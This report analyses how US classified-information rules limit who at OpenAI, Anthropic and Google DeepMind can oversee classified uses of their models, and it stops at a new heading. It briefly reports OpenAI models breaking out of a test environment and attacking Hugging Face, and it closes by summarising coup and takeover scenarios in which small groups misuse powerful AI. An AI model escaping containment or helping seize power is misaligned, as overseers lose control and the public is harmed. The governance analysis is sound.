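A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and publish a prospectus for investors. eCFR's *§ 230.171 Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* bars the company from including classified information in either document, even if another rule would require it. A companion rule, § 240.0-6, does the same for filings under the Securities Exchange Act, such as annual reports.

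Before leaving information out of a filing, the company must send the material to the responsible agency, which states in writing that the information is classified or that a decision is pending. The company files that statement in place of the missing information and may rely on it. If the agency decides that some information on the subject is safe to publish, it confirms that in writing too.

The rule covers only information that the government has classified under an executive order. An AI company could not use it to hide an embarrassing but unclassified fact, such as a customer's complaint that a model kept failing. Reading the rule alongside the ban on fraud also suggests that it does not permit false statements. On that reading, if a company told investors that it never makes exceptions to its usage policy, but had made one for a classified customer, it could not defend the statement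 by pointing out that the exception was secret. It would have to avoid making the claim.

### What companies tell investors

Defence contractors commonly warn in their annual reports that they can say little about classified programmes, so investors have less insight into the risks of those programmes. The AI companies' filings are newer, and the warnings known so far are more about losing government business than about the limits on what outsiders can learn.

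SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors in a filing that US federal agencies provided about one-fifth of its revenue in 2025. It said that some of its government contracts depend on the company keeping its facility clearances and on some employees holding personal ones. It warned that without them it might be "unable to bid on, win, or perform certain classified programs", and that customers could end existing contracts. The warning covers lost business but not the possibility that some of the people who run SpaceX may be unable to see the classified work, though press reports had already described Elon Musk's lack of access to the company's most secret programmes.

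*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's unusually long list of risks fills about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company also warned that it could lose visibility into its own operations for a reason unrelated to secrecy. Its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

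On the cover of the filing, Anthropic also describes its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors can read the company's policies and any government revenue it reports separately, but they can't check whether a particular classified use served that public benefit.

Companies can still say publicly that they do classified work. In its statement on the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic called itself the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks and said it had supported the military since June 2024. Investors therefore knew about this business before they read the prospectus.

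OpenAI's investors have less information. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which the regulator's staff can review before the public sees it, and that an offering "may be a while". If OpenAI goes ahead, it will have to publish the filing at least 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors. The filing could be the first formal account its investors see of the risks in its classified work.

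## Which employees can see the classified work

Most employees of a cleared company know no more about its classified work than an excluded director does. The company chooses whom to put forward for a clearance, but it must justify each request by the needs of a classified contract. At an AI company, this requirement limits how many safety researchers can examine a classified use of its models. Almost none of the employees who are not US citizens can do so.

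### The three conditions for access

Section 117.10 of NISPOM, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out how an employee meets the three conditions for access: eligibility, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need-to-know.

To establish eligibility, the employee fills out a detailed questionnaire about their background. Investigators check records and may hold interviews, and some agencies also require a polygraph test. The company's security officer can review the questionnaire only to check that it is complete and cannot share the answers within the company, so a research director can't use the process to look into a colleague's debts or relatives abroad.

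The employee signs the non-disclosure agreement in front of a witness. If the employee refuses, the company must deny them access and report the refusal to the government.

The company has the most influence over need-to-know, because it can help decide which tasks the contract includes. If the contract includes safety testing, the researchers who do it should qualify. If it covers only installing and maintaining the model, a researcher who wants to look for misuse has a weaker case for access. A company that wants its safety staff to have access can strengthen their case by listing their work in the contract.

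### No reserve of cleared staff

A company must limit its clearance requests to the minimum number of employees necessary for operational efficiency, and it may not use them to build "a cache of cleared employees". An AI company therefore can't get clearances for 50 safety researchers just in case something goes wrong on a classified network. It can request a clearance for a recruit before they start work, but only if they have accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of becoming eligible.

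The rule is more flexible about people who already have clearances. When a researcher leaves a classified project, the company can end their access and later restore it without a new investigation, provided the researcher has stayed with the company and remained eligible, the last investigation is still current, and no new adverse information has emerged. Over several contracts, a company could build up a group of researchers whose access it can restore quickly.

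The company can request clearances only for its employees and consultants. An academic who tests models could qualify as a consultant, but could see classified material only on the company's premises or during authorised classified visits. The clearance would be of little use if the company has no approved space and the agency won't arrange a visit.

### How long a clearance takes

DCSA says AI is cutting the time for background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). One official described using AI for very small decisions, which then go to a human. But officials must still decide whether the person is eligible, and intelligence and special access programmes require further approval. A company would therefore be unwise to promise a customer that a new engineer will be ready within days.

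DCSA can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if it has found no adverse information about the applicant. An engineer with temporary Secret eligibility still can't handle communications-security information. DCSA can withdraw temporary eligibility, and the employee can't appeal.

### The exception for non-citizens

Only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance, so green-card holders do not qualify. In rare cases, the government can give a non-citizen a "limited access authorization" for specified information on a particular contract. It can do so only if the person has unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for the contract, no US citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency approves.

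The authorisation never covers:

- Top Secret information
- intelligence information
- communications-security information
- Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, or the related category called Formerly Restricted Data
- information that the government has not approved for release to the person's own country, or whose disclosure to foreigners it has prohibited
- information from another government, if that government classified it or gave it in confidence

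It does not cover NATO information either, though a citizen of a NATO country can get separate access for a specific NATO contract.

Suppose the person who best understands an AI company's misuse detector is Canadian. If no suitable American is available, the government might let her examine Secret maintenance records that it can release to Canada. She could not look at prompts from analysts working with intelligence reports, even if the detector had failed on those prompts. A Chinese colleague with the same skills would have almost no chance of any access, because the information would have to be releasable to China.

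### How many AI researchers this affects

AI companies recruit from all over the world. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China, found that 38 percent of people who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had done their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. It also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

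These figures don't measure citizenship. The 70 percent includes immigrants who have since become US citizens and Americans who studied abroad, all of whom can apply for clearances. If 70 of 100 leading researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and 40 of those 70 were US citizens, the rule would bar 30 people from an ordinary clearance. The proportion of researchers barred at any AI company is unknown because company-level figures are not public.

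Citizenship doesn't guarantee a clearance. The government's guidelines also consider foreign influence, so a US citizen with close family in China may face more questions than a colleague without such ties, and could be refused.

Non-citizens can still help train the unclassified model that a customer later uses for classified work. If the model fails on a classified network, the people who know its weaknesses best may be unable to see what happened.

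Export rules can keep foreign employees away from unclassified models too. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for all of them. It also locked out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Export law treats permanent residents as US persons, so they might be allowed to work on an export-controlled model but not to see its classified uses.

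Just Security recommends that AI companies match their own vetting to each employee's access, with the strictest checks for those who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards. A June presidential memorandum listed help with personnel vetting among the assistance agencies could offer AI companies. Such vetting could reassure a customer, but it would not entitle anyone to see classified information.

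### The argument over Anthropic's foreign staff

In the 2026 litigation over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, the government argued that the company created a security risk by employing foreign nationals. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a declaration that its personnel go through the government's clearance vetting, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared staff had built the models for classified use.

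The reply can't apply to every foreign employee, because non-citizens can't get ordinary clearances. It is a good answer to worries about the people who prepared Claude for classified networks, but a weaker one to worries about uncleared foreign researchers who work on the underlying models. Anthropic's better argument about those researchers was that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before using it.

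The government later retreated from its broader claims about Anthropic's technology. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court found that the government still relied on only one factor unique to Anthropic, "trust", and that its distrust came from the company's public criticism. Foreign staff would have been a poor reason to single out Anthropic anyway, since its competitors recruit from the same pool.

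### What cleared safety researchers could check

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon relies on cleared engineers who help the government and on cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". Alignment researchers study how to make models act as people intend. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what "in the loop" means. The researchers might watch the models in use, review samples of the logs or only answer the engineers' questions.

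With access to the system, they could test whether OpenAI's classifiers catch forbidden requests. They could also confirm that the model the Pentagon uses still has its safety training and runs only in the cloud, as OpenAI promised.

Limits are much harder to check when they depend on what people intend or what they do with the model's answers. The agreement prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of US persons. A log could show that an analyst asked about someone living in Ohio, but not whether the analyst knew the person was American. The agreement also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. A researcher might see that a model ranked a list of targets but have no way to tell whether an officer reviewed the ranking before anyone fired.

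The announcement does not give the number of cleared staff. It also leaves out whom the safety researchers report to, whether they can stop a use and what they may tell executives who lack clearances. The figure of about 400 SpaceX employees with access to sensitive compartmented information dates from before the company bought xAI, so it does not show how many AI staff are cleared.

If a company allows exceptions to its limits, it needs someone with a clearance to decide on them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders raised such an arrangement in December 2025. By his account, the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time for permission to depart from one of its limits. To hear a classified reason, whoever answered would have needed a clearance and a need-to-know, and they might have had to decide without consulting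 the company's safety team.

### What they could tell their colleagues

A cleared researcher can't pass classified information to an uncleared colleague, even one who needs it to fix the model. But the researcher may be able to describe a fault without revealing the classified facts. The table gives likely outcomes inferred from the general rules, but the contracting agency's guidance would settle each case.

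| What the researcher finds | What uncleared colleagues could probably learn |
|---|---|
| The model refuses harmless requests | The type of request, with invented examples |
| A classifier misses a forbidden request | That the classifier has a gap, if describing it does not reveal the operation |
| The model fails at a particular military task | Perhaps only that it needs more testing |
| The customer may have broken the agreement | Possibly nothing, so the researcher must go to cleared managers, cleared lawyers or the agency |

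Anthropic had a simpler version of the first problem in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners on a fix. If the prompts had been classified, the engineers would have needed clearances to read them, or someone would have had to write harmless prompts that produced the same refusals.

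Substitute prompts take time to write and can leave out the cause of a fault. For example, a model might confuse two radar systems only when a prompt combines several classified details. If a cleared researcher removes those details, the fault may disappear, leaving the uncleared team unable to reproduce it.

### The example company's cleared staff

Suppose the hypothetical company has 4,000 employees, of whom 60 have clearances, and five of those 60 are safety researchers. Then at most 1.5% of the staff can see any classified work, and only 0.125% can see it and have the training to judge its safety.

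The need-to-know requirement reduces the second figure further. If three of the five researchers work on one contract and two on another, no more than 0.075% of the staff can judge the safety of either project. If one of the two researchers on the second contract resigns, the other has no one on the safety team to discuss a worrying result with. The company can apply for a replacement's clearance, but it was not allowed to clear a spare researcher in advance.

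A review by only a few employees can still be useful. Five good researchers with full access to the logs could learn more than 100 colleagues could without access. But if the five report to the executive who sold the contract, that executive may be able to keep their findings from everyone else who would object.

### Employees who object to uses they cannot see

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. A Google executive had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google had delivered it.

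Google publicly responded that the software flagged images for human review and was only for non-offensive uses. It later decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that commitment, and it has since agreed to supply models for classified systems.

In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They acted in their personal capacities, so the brief did not commit their employers. They could support Anthropic, which had refused to drop two usage limits, without opposing all classified work.

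In response to worries about hidden uses, OpenAI has said publicly that its software and cleared staff will help enforce its limits. It also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, though it does not expect this to happen. Most employees cannot check whether the safeguards are working. They have to trust the few colleagues who can, and those colleagues may not be free to explain their conclusions.

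If a cleared employee no longer wants access to classified information, the company must report this to the government, along with the reason. The rule sets no penalty for asking to give up access, but a researcher who leaves a project in protest should expect officials to find out why.

Raising a concern with the customer can also hurt the company. The Pentagon held an Anthropic executive's question about one operation against the company. However, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the administrative record did not show what the executive was worried about. The concern could have been the legality or morality of the operation, or just whether Claude could do the job.

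### Security hotlines and their limits

Under section 117.7(j) of NISPOM, federal agencies maintain hotlines that contractors' employees can use to report known or suspected security irregularities "without fear of reprisal". A company must tell all its personnel about these hotlines, including those without clearances. The rule encourages employees to use the company's own reporting channels but offers the hotline as an alternative.

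An engineer could use a hotline to report that a manager had copied classified logs onto a personal laptop. The hotline is less suitable for reporting that a model gives unreliable answers or that a customer is breaking the company's usage policy, because neither necessarily involves a security breach. Section 117.7(j) does not require the agency to tell the company's board about a report, and it gives employees no remedy for reprisals. It also does not permit callers to discuss classified details on an ordinary telephone line.

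A separate federal law protects many employees of defence contractors when they tell an inspector general or Congress about lawbreaking or a substantial danger to public health or safety. It has exceptions for intelligence work and does not let employees give classified information to anyone not authorised to receive it.

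## OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust under these rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body, separate from the ordinary board, meant to keep the company to its mission. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints every director, and one of the foundation's committees can stop the release of a model. Anthropic's trust elects most of the directors but cannot itself stop a release. NISPOM was not written with either body in mind, and DCSA does not publish its decisions on individual companies, so how the rules apply to them has to be inferred.

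### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The original non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and took 26% of the shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation controls the company through special rights to appoint all of its directors and replace them at any time, rather than through its 26% stake.

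Most directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. Bret Taylor chairs both. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that David Vélez of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Robin Vince of the bank BNY have joined both boards. If nobody has left, the company's board now has nine members.

The foundation's safety and security committee oversees safety across OpenAI. It began in May 2024 as a group that only made recommendations to the board, with Altman as a member (OpenAI (2024)). Its current chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has joined the committee on the same terms, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

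The committee's present powers come from OpenAI's negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 commitments that OpenAI made to them. These matter most here:

- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
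- The foundation's committee oversees safety and security practices and can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting the release of a model.
- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, a second director besides Kolter must serve on the foundation's board alone. Christiano's appointment appears to meet this condition.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back.

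The campaign group is less impressed. It found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help with oversight. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The group could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier failures of the same kind. This is weak evidence that the committee was not told, since it may have known and said nothing in public, but secrecy law did not prevent OpenAI from telling it. The group has also asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract.

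### Is the foundation a parent company?

The foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group, so by share count it lacks the majority of voting securities that would make it the parent under NISPOM. But it is the only shareholder that can appoint directors, so if voting securities are measured by that power, the foundation holds all of them.

The second reading is better because the definition concerns the choice of directors, not the right to profits. Not For Private Gain describes the foundation's right to dismiss directors as non-exclusive, so other shareholders may be able to remove a director, but they could not choose the replacement. Even if DCSA decided that the foundation was not a parent, it could list the foundation among the key management personnel because of the foundation's influence over the company. The prescribed exclusion wording on the eCFR has a space for an entity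 as well as a person.

If OpenAI Group holds a facility clearance and DCSA treats the foundation as its parent, the foundation needs either its own clearance or a formal exclusion.

A non-profit can hold a facility clearance, as many universities do. But OpenAI's foundation would need a senior management official and a facility security officer, and in September 2026 it had not yet appointed a chief executive. An agency would also have to agree that the foundation needs classified information, even though all the engineers who do the work are at the company.

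Exclusion is easier, but it is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI promised the attorneys general. In DCSA's model resolution for corporations, the parent lets the subsidiary act "completely independent" of it in performing classified contracts. Under the commitments, the foundation's committee must oversee the safety practices "of the Corporation and its controlled affiliates". If the foundation signed DCSA's wording, it would be promising the federal government to stay out of classified work whose safety practices it has already promised two states to oversee. Moving the work into a new subsidiary would not solve the problem, because that subsidiary would also be a controlled affiliate. OpenAI's best course would be to ask DCSA for the narrower wording limited to safeguarding.

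Excluding the foundation would also affect directors who have clearances. The safety committee is part of the foundation, so it would have no access either, whatever its members know from other posts. A director who learned a secret through the company's board could not repeat it to the committee, but could vote to halt the model without explaining why.

### Can OpenAI exclude the committee's members?

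OpenAI would have only a weak argument for leaving Kolter and Christiano off its list of key management personnel on the grounds that they are neither directors nor officers of the company. Indirect authority over classified contracts is enough to put someone on the list, and a committee that can halt a model on a classified network has that authority.

To exclude the committee's members, the company's board would have to make the usual declaration that they are not in a position to adversely affect classified contracts. There is a reasonable case for making it. No member can halt a model alone, so each is in much the same position as an ordinary director with one vote. And if the committee stops a model before release, the classified customer has not received it, so there is no contract performance to disrupt.

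The opposing argument is that OpenAI gave the committee this power so that it could override the company. The committee is also much smaller than the board. If it had five members, three could stop a model that a military unit was waiting for. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon through the cloud and keeps control of the safety software around its models, so customers presumably receive ongoing updates, and halting one could disrupt a contract already under way. If OpenAI assures the attorneys general that the committee has effective power to stop a model, it can hardly assure DCSA that the committee's members cannot affect classified work.

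The exclusion of the committee's members is probably truthful if the committee can only hold back a model's first general release, but the board should not sign the exclusion if the committee can withdraw a model from a running classified system. OpenAI has not published the document that sets out the committee's authority or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders can't tell which of these powers the committee has.

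If DCSA refused to accept the exclusions, the members would need clearances, and the government would gain a say over who sits on the committee. The foundation was created to be independent of the company, but it would then depend on the government, which is the company's customer.

### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and they elect their own successors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names four current trustees:

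- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October

The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's charter, describes the board as it stood on 7 October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell (the last inferred by elimination), and its fourth seat was empty. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred investors had elected Yasmin Razavi.

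After the public offering in November, the trust still chooses a majority of Anthropic's directors. The co-founders' company now chooses the rest, through a single share that carries 50.1% of the general votes. Two of Anthropic's suppliers bought shares in the offering, Google for about $10 billion and Broadcom for about $1 billion (Zinner, 2026, in *Anthropic After the IPO*), but these purchases do not let either company choose a director.

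Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. Employees received a class of shares that carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust would run Anthropic once enough founders had left.

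Accounts of the trust's direct power differ. A few days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, said the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic expressly denies in the filing that the trust has any authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

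Anthropic's charter has entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions since at least 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026, those actions included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, as loops reads the charter.

### How the rules would treat the trust and the founders

Anthropic has no obvious parent. The trust has all the votes for four of the seven board seats, and the founders' company has a bare majority of the votes for the other three. The parent is the trust if DCSA looks at who controls the board, but the founders' company if it looks at who wins an ordinary shareholder vote. A strict official could exclude both to be safe.

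The founders' company should cause little difficulty. Its only business is holding a share, so it needs no classified information. Its seven members include Anthropic's chief executive and president, and Anthropic names the president, Daniela Amodei, as chair of the board too. Both would normally need Top Secret clearances to match Anthropic's. But voting the share takes a majority of four founders, so at least two others would have to agree, and membership in the founders' company alone gives them no access to classified information.

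The trustees are harder to classify, but they are probably key management personnel, because their power to elect and remove most of the board gives them considerable indirect authority. Anthropic could argue that they do not manage anything and so do not qualify, especially since it told investors that they have no authority over strategy.

Excluding the trustees would nevertheless be more honest than excluding the members of OpenAI's safety committee, because a trustee cannot halt a deployment. The trustees could only replace directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and each step takes a collective vote. An official might still object that the threat of removal influences directors well before anyone carries it out.

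A company can more easily exclude an oversight body and proceed with a classified project when that body has less power over the project. A company that wanted an easy clearance process would therefore copy Anthropic's trust rather than OpenAI's committee.

Anthropic could also have trouble giving a trustee access to classified information. If DCSA accepted that the trustees were not key management personnel, the company would have to hire a trustee as a consultant before it could request a clearance for them. Hiring the trustee would compromise the independence that makes a trustee worth consulting.

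DCSA would normally expect Anthropic to exclude the trust-elected directors from classified information. The trust would then have chosen most of the board, but only the founders' side would know what the classified work was for.

The SF 328 also includes a question on directors who work for foreign interests. Anthropic would have to declare Narasimhan's position as head of Novartis, a Swiss drug company, and OpenAI would probably have to declare Vélez's position at Nubank.

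### Who has a government security background

Several of these people have worked on national security. The last column gives DCSA's likely treatment of the position, whatever the person's history.

| Person | Position | Government experience | Likely treatment of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of OpenAI's foundation and company; joined the safety committee in 2024 | Retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | Exclusion as a company director, unless his duties require access |
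| Paul Christiano | Director of OpenAI's foundation and member of its safety committee | Adviser at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Depends on the committee's power over classified work |
| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic trustee | Former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Exclusion, if DCSA lists the trustees at all |
| Christopher Stubbs | Anthropic trustee | Member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence | The same |
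| Chris Liddell | Anthropic director | Former White House deputy chief of staff | Exclusion, unless his duties require access |

None of this shows who holds a clearance today, since officials usually lose their access when they leave a post.

Nakasone would be the natural choice if OpenAI wanted a cleared director to oversee its classified work. He could judge whether a military request made sense, and he has a seat on the company's board, which Kolter and Christiano lack. But he spent his career in the military and intelligence agencies that are the customers for this work, so his approval may not reassure someone who doubts that those agencies can be trusted with these models.

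Christiano knows far more about how models go wrong, and his government work has included testing them for capabilities that matter to national security. But in that job he has recused himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Any secrets he learned there would belong to the government, so he could not share them with the safety committee.

### An agency asks for a model with fewer refusals

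Suppose an agency wants a version of a company's best model for a classified programme because the ordinary model refuses too many of the agency's analysts' questions about weapons and computer intrusion. The programme's purpose and the list of subjects are Secret, but the contract's existence and price are not.

Such requests are realistic. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said that they refused less often when working with classified material. A model that refuses to summarise a captured bomb-making manual can't help the people trying to prevent the bombing. But reducing refusals could also make the model more willing to help with something the company has promised to prevent, and only people who know the programme can tell the difference.

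At OpenAI, the request would go to the cleared engineers who work with the government. If Altman is the senior management official, he must know about it. He would have to compare it with the terms OpenAI published in February, when it ruled out giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. OpenAI also said it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. A model that answers more questions about explosives but keeps its other limits falls between the ordinary product and what OpenAI ruled out, so somebody has to decide whether the limit on explosives questions is a key safeguard.

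According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's safety framework makes an internal advisory group responsible for judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Its members would need clearances and a need-to-know to read the agency's reasons.

Retraining a model to refuse less looks like a safety decision, in which case the foundation's committee could stop it. Managers could reply that the committee had already approved the original model and that adjusting it for one customer is routine. OpenAI has not publicly defined the committee's remit, so either side could be right. If a Pentagon intelligence agency requested the retraining, OpenAI would require a new agreement, which would at least give the uncleared directors a document to ask about.

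Without access, the committee could still ask for unclassified test results on the altered model and withhold its approval until they arrived. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee has delayed models simply by asking for more data. But it would first have to know that the altered model exists, and the agency may have classified that fact too.

Anthropic is unlikely to get such a request while its dispute with the government continues. If it did, Dario Amodei and the cleared managers could probably agree to it on their own, unless the board had reserved such decisions for itself. The founders' share would not matter, because shareholders would not vote on it. The trustees have no publicly known right to approve individual deployments.

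The trustees are most likely to hear about it through the right to advance notice when Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model, if that right survived the offering. Under Anthropic's earlier arrangement with the Pentagon, the company could not see the prompts or switch the model off, which is a good argument that it had transferred the model. Anthropic could answer that it had only licensed a copy, which is not a transfer. Even if the trustees won that argument, the notice could contain only unclassified facts, perhaps just the model's name and the date.

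| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Managers, and the foundation's safety committee if the change counts as a safety decision | Managers, and the board if it has reserved the decision |
| Who may hear the classified reason | Cleared staff, the chief executive and the chair, if each has a need-to-know | The same |
| Who would see only an unclassified trace | Most directors and probably the whole safety committee | The directors the trust elected, and the trustees |
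| What those people could do | Halt the model, or replace the company's directors | Dismiss the chief executive, or replace the trust's directors |

The trace might be an extra entry in the company's list of models. A director who noticed that the list had grown from six models to seven could ask what the seventh was for. OpenAI's committee could act on that suspicion the same week, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors to act or elect new ones. Either way, the trustees would be asking directors to overrule the chief executive about a programme that none of them could discuss.

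The attorneys general would probably learn least of all. They can ask OpenAI whether the committee approved a model, but state office does not by itself entitle them to classified information, and a state agreement cannot override the federal law that protects it. If OpenAI answered that it could not discuss the matter, California and Delaware would have no simple way to find out whether it had kept its commitments.

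### Google DeepMind inside a listed company

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the foundation or the trust. It is part of Google, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, largely control its listed parent, Alphabet, through shares with extra votes. DeepMind negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Managers and the councils they appoint therefore make the decisions about the safety of DeepMind's models.

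The clearance is easier for Google because it already has a US subsidiary, Google Public Sector, for its government business. If that subsidiary held the facility clearance, Google and Alphabet, as its parents, could exclude themselves by resolution, and no outside body with the power to halt models would complicate that resolution. Alphabet's directors would be in the same position as those of any large contractor, except that a classified AI contract would be such a small part of the business that they might never ask about it.

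DeepMind's difficulty is its staff. The company is based in London, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is British. British researchers could at best get the limited authorisation for non-citizens, which would bar them from Top Secret and intelligence work. A British clearance would not help, because it only governs access to British secrets. Classified material normally has to go abroad through government channels, so an American team could not just send a log to London.

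If the same agency asked Google for a model with fewer refusals, researchers in London could use invented examples to develop a method for reducing refusals. Cleared colleagues in the United States would then apply it to the agency's list of subjects. The London researchers would know that someone had wanted the method, and might guess why, but they could not check how far their colleagues had taken it. They would also have no committee or trust outside management to which they could take their doubts.

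## Keeping classified work under the company's own oversight

Normally, a chief executive who lets a customer use a model in a way the board would reject risks an employee telling the board. On a classified programme, telling the board may be a crime. A few cleared executives and officials could therefore agree on uses of a powerful model while the law keeps most of the directors, the shareholders and the staff from finding out.

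In the earlier example, an agency asked the company to retrain a model to stop refusing target-selection requests. Only four people would need to take part: an agency official, the chief executive and two engineers. The president and the chair also have clearances, but nobody has to tell them about a programme for which they have no need-to-know. All four participants might sincerely believe the use was justified, and none would have to break a security rule to keep it secret.

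### Who has made this argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the fullest version of this argument. Past coups needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn somebody. Forethought argues that AI systems better than top experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could do much of these people's work, so a very small group could seize power even in an established democracy.

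It describes exclusive access as one danger. As models become more dangerous, companies will let fewer people use them. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored use, citing productivity, for example, and a head of state or a general could do so citing national security. Employees would find it hard to stop them.

Forethought's argument concerns access to models, so applying it to facility clearances is an inference. The two are connected because a classified contract gives executives and officials a lawful reason to limit access to a few people. In a similar hypothetical scenario from Forethought, a handful of officers with clearances for the best hacking tools take over the military's AI adviser and use it to tell everyone that a coup has already succeeded.

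Other work focuses on executives. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next model and gradually use it to gain power. Governments know little about models that companies run only internally, which would help such a group move fast and in secret. On a classified programme, someone in government does know about the model, but that offers no protection if that official is part of the plan. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that after a sudden jump in capability, executives may face unusual temptation or pressure to subvert their own systems.

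An executive is probably more likely to agree to a questionable use of the company's AI to keep a contract than to try to seize power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the government can shape what AI companies offer because each company negotiates alone. Close ties with national security agencies are also very valuable commercially.

The coup scenarios are hypothetical, and Forethought said they required AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. But it also said safeguards must be ready before such systems arrive. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Clearances are slow, so if a board waits for an obvious danger before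 applying to clear more directors, its company could develop several more models before the clearances come through.

### The case for the existing checks

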